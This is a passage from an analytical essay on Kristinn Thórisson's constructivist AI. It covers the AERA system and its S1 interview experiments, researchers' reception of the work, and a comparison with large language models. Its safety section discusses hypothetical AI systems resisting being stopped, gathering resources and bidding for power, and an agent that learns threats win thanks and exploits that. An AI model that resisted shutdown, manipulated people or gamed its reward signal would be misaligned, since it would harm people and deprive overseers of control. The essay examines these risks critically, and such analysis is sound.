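If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, the executive suspends it. A suspended model still makes predictions, but the active models don't use them, and it can be reactivated if its predictions start coming true. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, the executive deletes it. AERA bases these decisions on a fixed number of recent cases instead of the whole record, so a long run of past successes doesn't protect a model after conditions have changed. AERA can also delete the models that have gone unused for longest.

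Each match between an input and a program creates a job, and a queue determines which job runs next. For a prediction, the priority is the usefulness of the model multiplied by the urgency and likelihood of the input. A model is useful if it serves the system's most valuable current goals. Urgency rises towards 1 as the deadline approaches. For example, if the most distant deadline is 9 seconds away and the small constant in the formula is 1 second, an input with 2 seconds left has an urgency of 0.8 and one with 8 seconds left has an urgency of 0.2.

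When AERA has too many jobs, it delays the less valuable ones and cancels many of them. It takes up more speculative jobs when it has time to spare. Learning goes through the same queue and gets more priority when a kind of prediction becomes less successful than it was. The queue ranks predicting, planning and learning together, so AERA meets the demand for attention that reaches every part of a system without an attention module.

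AERA changes itself by adding small models, testing them in use and removing those that do badly. It doesn't need to prove that a change is an improvement. Co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial, but nobody had managed to build one.

But AERA can program only part of itself. It writes and deletes models, but it cannot change the executive, which people wrote and which contains the algorithms that create, score and schedule those models. Nivel and colleagues also deliberately give it no control over how its motivations are managed.

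### The HUMANOBS interviews

The project tested AERA with an agent called S1, which watched two people talk and then took the place of one of them. The people met in a virtual room, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones picked up their speech. S1 had to learn both roles, interviewer and interviewee.

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a conference paper of 2014, give further details of the same two experiments:

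| | Moving blocks | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The interviewer asks for objects to be moved | The interviewer asks about materials and recycling |
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres | Six, including a can, a glass bottle and a newspaper |
| Who speaks | Interviewer only | Both |
| Vocabulary | About a dozen words | 100 words |
| Time S1 observed | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
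| Turns S1 observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Length of test | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the seed had four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at), models of what each does, and four categories of input: object type, colour, speech and the speaker's role. It also had a few goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which S1 could tell it had done from a "thank you" or a new question. For the recycling interview, the designers added rewards for speaking and for getting the other person to speak.

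S1 also depended on software it had not learned. A Microsoft speech recogniser turned sound into words, and in the recycling interview a filter removed everything outside the 100-word vocabulary. Another program analysed tone of voice. The virtual room supplied the positions of body parts and objects, so S1 did not have to recognise a cube in a camera image. Nivel and colleagues do not say what computers S1 ran on.

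S1 still learned an impressive range of skills. It learned to point while saying "there" and to interpret "it" as the object most relevant to its current goals. In the recycling interview, it learned word order without a grammar, and it asked and answered questions at suitable moments. Thórisson had written Gandalf's turn-taking rules by hand, but S1 learned its own by observation. It could also add models for new skills, which the radio host could not do. These results are the strongest evidence that a constructivist system can take over work that designers used to do.

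### How far the results go

The developers looked for errors by watching videos of the tests. They also ran a t-pattern analysis, which searches for sequences of events that recur with similar timing more often than expected by chance. In the recycling interview, one pattern of 49 events appeared both when two people talked and when S1 took either role, and it covered 77% of the combined time. S1 took turns slightly more slowly than people did and had a smaller range of behaviour. The analysis shows that the conversations had a similar rhythm and order, but it doesn't test whether S1 understood what it was saying about recycling.

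Zero errors in the test is also compatible with a small underlying error rate. S1 had observed about 400 turns an hour, and at that pace a 15-minute test contains about 100 turns. If the turns are independent, a system with a 3% error rate per turn would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of making no errors. The 2013 report describes the test recordings as "tens of minutes" long, which would lower that chance somewhat.

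The test conditions were favourable too. The two people were developers of the system, they tried to avoid mistakes, and S1 was tested with one of the people it had observed. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect language would have raised the observation time well above 20 hours.

The researchers did not test a rival system on the task. They compared S1's pace with Gandalf's and found S1's closer to that of human conversation, but a simple program that stored the 8,000 turns and replayed the best match would have been a more useful baseline. Such a program might have done quite well, because the interviews drew on a limited set of facts about a few objects. The papers report no questions about a material that S1 had never heard anyone discuss, and no test by a group outside the project.

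One episode counts against simple replay. The developers set a time limit, and S1 saw the interviewer interrupt as the limit approached. When S1 was the interviewer, the person deliberately answered the first questions at length, something S1 had never observed. S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun and its goals would fail. An AERA system should behave this way if its models capture the reason for an action, but the evidence would be much more persuasive with more than one such case.

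Nivel and colleagues argue that S1 and its successors could handle a vast number of other tasks because AERA's representations are not specific to conversation. The experiments show only that one design can learn two related tasks in one virtual setting, with a seed suited to them. To show generality, the developers would need to run the same executive on a very different task, such as repairing a machine, and report how much of the seed they had to rewrite.

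Another concern is that S1 needed about 480 times as much observation time for the recycling interview as for moving blocks, which Nivel and colleagues attribute to the many possible combinations of words. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and Nivel and colleagues say it was too early to claim that AERA could scale. They had built tools that would let AERA model its own operation and compile frequently used chains into faster code, but S1 did not use its self-modelling to control itself.

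### Work since the interviews

S1 learned only when something unexpected happened. It had no curiosity, meaning it could not form a hypothesis and try an experiment to fill a gap in its knowledge. It also could not learn that two things were similar, which made analogy difficult. Much of the later research addresses these limits.

The abstracts in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* set out the theory. A 2019 paper defines cumulative learning as using existing knowledge to learn new things without damaging that knowledge, and notes that researchers had demonstrated relatively few examples. The 2020 paper on seed-programmed learning proposes that a learner should start from observed correlations and analogies and build them into small causal models. In 2021 Thórisson argued that a general learner must also generate explanations for itself, because it needs to inspect how it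 reached its knowledge in order to improve it. None of these three abstracts describes a particular task or gives a measured result.

More recent titles suggest a move towards building these abilities. They include a 2023 paper on self-explanation, a 2024 paper on planning and explanation, and Arash Sheikhlar's 2024 doctoral thesis on how a machine can generalise about causes. OpenAERA's *Publications* lists five papers under "Evaluation & Demonstration". Two are about how S1 learned to communicate, and the other three, judging by their titles, are about methods of evaluating AI. Papers under other headings may also contain demonstrations.

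## How other researchers responded, and what trained models show

The people who built AERA also ran its main experiments, so other researchers' views are a useful check. Thórisson's most sympathetic readers were people who treat artificial general intelligence as its own field. He helped create that community as a co-founder of the AGI Society, and several of his supporters in it have also written papers with him.

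### Reception among AGI researchers

Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel invited Thórisson to contribute to their 2012 book on the theoretical foundations of AGI. In *What Is the Matter Here?*, they report that most AGI researchers think bundling specialised systems together cannot produce a general one. This is close to Thórisson's starting point, but the contributors disagreed about what to do instead. Itamar Arel proposed a design with only two modules, for perception and action. Goertzel and his co-authors defended combining several architectures so that their processes help one another. Thórisson wanted the system to construct its own architecture. The invitation shows that his peers took him seriously, but not that they agreed with him, since Wang and Goertzel summarise his proposal without judging it.

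The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* devoted an issue to self-programming in the same year. Thórisson edited it with Wang, Eric Nivel and Ricardo Sanz, who all wrote papers with him on AERA or related work. In their editorial, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, define self-programming as a process that takes a goal and a set of basic actions and composes a program to reach the goal. They distinguish three levels:

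- At level one, the system combines the actions it already has.
- At level two, it also creates new basic actions.
- At level three, it can also change the principles by which it does these things.

They warn that a system with more levels is more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyse. Without good principles to guide it, a self-programming system may do worse than an ordinary one because it has more ways to go wrong. They list Ikon Flux with six other approaches, including genetic programming and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards what to do in each situation. The list connects Thórisson's work to a broad body of research, but it isn't an outside endorsement, since two of the four editors had worked on Ikon Flux.

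Thórisson and his colleagues also won prizes for their research in 2012, 2013 and 2024. OpenAERA lists another, a 2014 best paper award for the paper on how S1 acquired language. The award came from a Lisbon conference on intelligent systems and agents, which is some evidence of interest beyond the AGI conferences, though reviewers can give a paper an award without rerunning the system it describes.

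### Little use outside the circle

There is little evidence that groups without ties to Thórisson have built systems by his methodology or repeated his experiments. He is an author of everything on OpenAERA's list of key publications except two papers by Wang and a master's thesis from Reykjavik University.

According to Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence*, Henry Minsky's company Leela AI takes a very similar approach to Thórisson's in software that tracks people and machines on factory floors. Minsky and Thórisson co-wrote a 2022 paper about the future of AI research. Nivel and Bas Steunebrink, who both worked on AERA, present a different design in *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022), which appeared in a volume that Thórisson edited. The three reject both the view that large language models will soon become generally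 intelligent and the view that general intelligence cannot exist.

In *ActPC-Chem*, Goertzel (2024) gives the most detailed comparison with a rival design. He proposes a "digital primordial soup" of small rules that rewrite data and one another. The system would use its rules to predict what happens next, compare the prediction with the observed result, then try changing a rule and keep the change if it reduced the error. Goertzel writes that some experiments with AERA are probably the closest anyone has come to running such a soup at scale, and he sees AERA's cycle of predicting, measuring error and revising as similar to his own.

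But Goertzel thinks the general idea doesn't require AERA's specific methods for representing and executing rules, learning and directing attention. He says these methods don't always fit the mathematics or the other tools he wants to use. A single rule also means something different in the two designs. In AERA, a person can read one model as a claim about cause and effect. Goertzel compares his rules to neurons, which matter mainly in large numbers, so his design would probably be less readable than AERA. He illustrates it with thought experiments about a virtual bug rather than test results, so his paper shows that AERA influenced his thinking, but not which design works better.

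Johnston's survey of constructivist AI, *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), covers dozens of approaches and gives Thórisson one paragraph. Johnston calls the results with S1 promising and treats AERA's models as schemas in Piaget's sense. The word "constructivist" is also used well beyond Thórisson's methodology. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* has an aim similar to Thórisson's, an agent whose mental functions develop from a small "functional core", but takes its constructivism from Piaget. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the word has a more social meaning, in which AI learns and evolves together with the people who use it.

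### The exchange over safety

Thórisson also thought that constructivist systems would be safer than most people feared. In the 2014 MIRI interview, Luke Muehlhauser asked him whether designers should build AGI for safety from the ground up, as engineers do with autopilot software. Thórisson preferred to control how people apply knowledge rather than ban research. He said he attaches a clause to his own software licences that forbids uses such as invading privacy or preparing for war.

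He then took up an argument he associated with Stephen Hawking, that a superhuman AI would have to set its own subgoals, so people could not directly control them or be sure it would behave safely. Thórisson thought this conclusion rested on incorrect premises, and Muehlhauser asked which ones.

Thórisson answered that people expect future systems to have the faults of present software. He described two sources of unpredictability in that software. Programmers make mistakes that appear only in particular combinations of internal state and situation, and nobody can test every combination. Ordinary software also cannot examine how it achieves its goals, so it cannot look for better ways. He argued that a system with explicit goals and a model of itself would be more predictable in both respects, and that people could "open the hood" and look inside. He compared this to knowing your grandmother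 well enough to predict that she won't rob a bank. He suggested that future superhuman software might be "more akin to an autonomous hammer" than to a malevolent dictator.

Muehlhauser thought Hawking and others were probably worried for the kind of reasons that motivated Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rather than about buggy software or deranged minds. On that view, a system can be dangerous because it works well. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and resist being stopped, and people find it very hard to specify everything they value. Muehlhauser asked whether Thórisson's points undercut that reasoning too. Thórisson replied, "Yes, absolutely", and the interview ended without an explanation.

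The exchange leaves Muehlhauser's objection unanswered. Thórisson has a good argument that people could debug a readable system more easily, and AERA's models are much easier to read than the inside of a neural network. But a system can be predictable and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose an AERA agent has the goal of pleasing an interviewer and recognises success by the words "thank you". If it discovers that threats produce thanks, a good model of itself will help it threaten people more effectively. Developers who read its models might notice the plan in time, which is an advantage, but they would have to find the relevant models among many others.

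The grandmother comparison doesn't help much either. We can predict our grandmother's behavior because we have known her for years and know many other people. We would have neither advantage with a new kind of machine.

Thórisson's earlier editorial also gives reason to doubt his confidence. He and his co-editors note that in the approach behind Ikon Flux, derived goals "may become logically independent" of the original ones, which is close to the worry he attributed to Hawking. In the interview, he did acknowledge that his group was in the middle of this research and had much left to explore.

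A year later he co-wrote *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015), which is considerably more cautious. It says that nobody can predict the "middle-to-long term behavior" of an adaptive system in a complex, unknown environment, even with its full source code, because the system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. It concludes that mathematical guarantees of safety are impossible and that the best hope is to educate the system well. This is compatible with the claim that AERA is more predictable than ordinary software, but hard to reconcile with Thórisson's 2014 statement that the pessimists' concerns had no relevance to his work.

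Bieger and colleagues also supply part of the argument missing from the interview. They argue that a new AGI would begin as a "baby" with little knowledge, so developers could watch for rapid self-improvement or harmful skills and intervene. A system with limited resources might never conclude people were in its way. It might value them as partners, or decide a bid for power was too likely to fail.

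These are reasons to think that disaster is not inevitable, but they don't show that it is unlikely. The plan also depends on the system starting out harmlessly ignorant. Bieger and colleagues say that to avoid a sudden takeoff, developers must prevent a system from acquiring vast knowledge suddenly, for example through internet access. Developers of large language models instead train them on enormous collections of text before release, so these systems already know a great deal when the public first uses them.

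### Are trained networks hand-built?

Large language models are also the hardest case for Thórisson's division of AI into two kinds. In the MIRI interview, he classed every existing approach as constructionist, including "sub-symbolic" ones, a category that covers neural networks. The editorial on self-programming suggests a reason. Thórisson and colleagues don't count learning as self-programming if it only adjusts a program's parameters, because it doesn't compose a program out of actions. A neural network learns by adjusting numbers called weights, while people choose its layers, its training procedure and most of its data.

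But the editorial counts reinforcement learning as an approach to self-programming, and developers now use it widely to train language models. An AI agent that writes and runs code to carry out a request also fits level one quite well, since it takes a goal and a set of available actions and composes a program. If it saves a useful function and calls it again later, it arguably reaches level two.

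Other researchers draw the boundary of constructivist AI differently. Johnston includes neural networks from Google DeepMind in his survey and says they create new features "by default". *Measuring the Machine* links the return of constructivist concepts in AI to pre-trained deep learning, particularly since 2017. Johnston also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who in 1999 wanted machines rather than people to construct features and predicted that his field would concentrate on constructivism for decades. The idea that machines should build their own knowledge therefore had prominent support well before Thórisson's 2009 paper, though Thórisson went further by asking for an architecture that grows.

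AERA makes it harder to defend classifying neural networks as constructionist. Computer Weekly reports that S1 started with two pages of seed code and wrote more than 100 pages of its own. The program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with what it produces, and no programmer writes the model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry. A network's layers stay the same throughout training, but AERA also has a fixed part, an executive that people wrote and AERA cannot change. If AERA counts as constructivist despite this, fixed layers are not enough to make a neural network constructionist.

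AERA still differs from trained models in that it learns while it works and stores what it learns as statements it can inspect. Both differences matter to Thórisson's aims, but they are narrower than a difference between systems that people build and systems that build themselves.

### What the breadth of current models shows

The Computer Weekly article, published after ChatGPT's release, describes every AI system of the time as limited to solving problems in one domain. That was doubtful then and is false now, since a single language model can write software, translate, and answer questions about law or chemistry. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months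 since 2019 on a set of mostly software tasks, and had reached about an hour.

If these models are constructionist, as Thórisson's 2014 classification implies, their breadth counts against his claim that such methods cannot lead to general intelligence. He expected hand-built systems to learn only where their designers had provided for it, and he described the gains from better methods as "at best linear". METR's doubling looks very different, although the comparison is loose because Thórisson was comparing effort with the size of a system, whereas METR tracks task length over time. METR's tasks also don't test whether a machine can learn to fix cars, do the dishes and cook dinner, so he can still maintain that full general intelligence is out of reach, but that claim is much less plausible than it was in 2009.

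Training is better described as partly self-construction, since the network develops abilities that nobody programmed individually. On that description, the results support Thórisson's broad idea that people cannot write all of a general system's knowledge by hand, but he also misclassified the most successful examples of self-construction. The results give little support to his more specific engineering advice. Developers produced systems with broad abilities without building networks from small components that the system can read, and without the close link between software and processor timing that he recommended.

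### Which of Thórisson's criteria they still miss

Continuous learning is the clearest gap. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* objects that pre-training uses static data while the world keeps changing, and Goertzel makes a similar complaint about training in batches. A released model can use new information during a task and may save notes for later, but its weights generally stay the same until its developers train it again. It therefore falls short of the cumulative learning Thórisson asks for.

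Current models also leave many decisions to people. In the MIRI interview, Thórisson said that an autonomous system should identify worthwhile tasks, determine which inputs and outputs they need, and train itself to do them. Developers still make most of these choices when they train a model, and a model doesn't redesign its own layers while it runs. Thórisson also said that virtually no system of the time could reuse its skills or generate suitable subgoals. Agents built on language models now do both to some extent, for example when they divide a programming task into parts and reuse code they have written.

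In recent years, Thórisson has stressed causal understanding more than any other criterion. In their 2022 abstract, Thórisson and Minsky argue that general intelligence requires causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development in a single system. Thórisson told Computer Weekly that deep neural networks "cannot reliably separate spurious correlation from causally-dependent correlation", even when their training data include causal information. He concluded that the networks cannot indicate to users when their output is made up, and that people cannot fully trust them.

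Thórisson is right that correlations alone often leave the cause undetermined. But this is a limit of the data as well as the network, and AERA faces it too when it learns by observation, as with the falling barometer. A learner that can act has better evidence, because it can change one thing and see what follows. Neural networks can also learn this way, through reinforcement learning in an environment that responds to their actions. His criticism therefore applies better to networks that only observe than to neural networks in general. Acting helps less in medicine or economics, where experiments are slow and many causes operate together.

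Thórisson told Computer Weekly that constructivism was a useful starting point for handling novelty and managing experience, but that there was "a long way to go" before systems could model causality effectively on their own. In the same article, he repeated his strongest wording from 2009, that self-organising architectures are "the only way". He predicted that a new paradigm would replace artificial neural networks over the next three decades.
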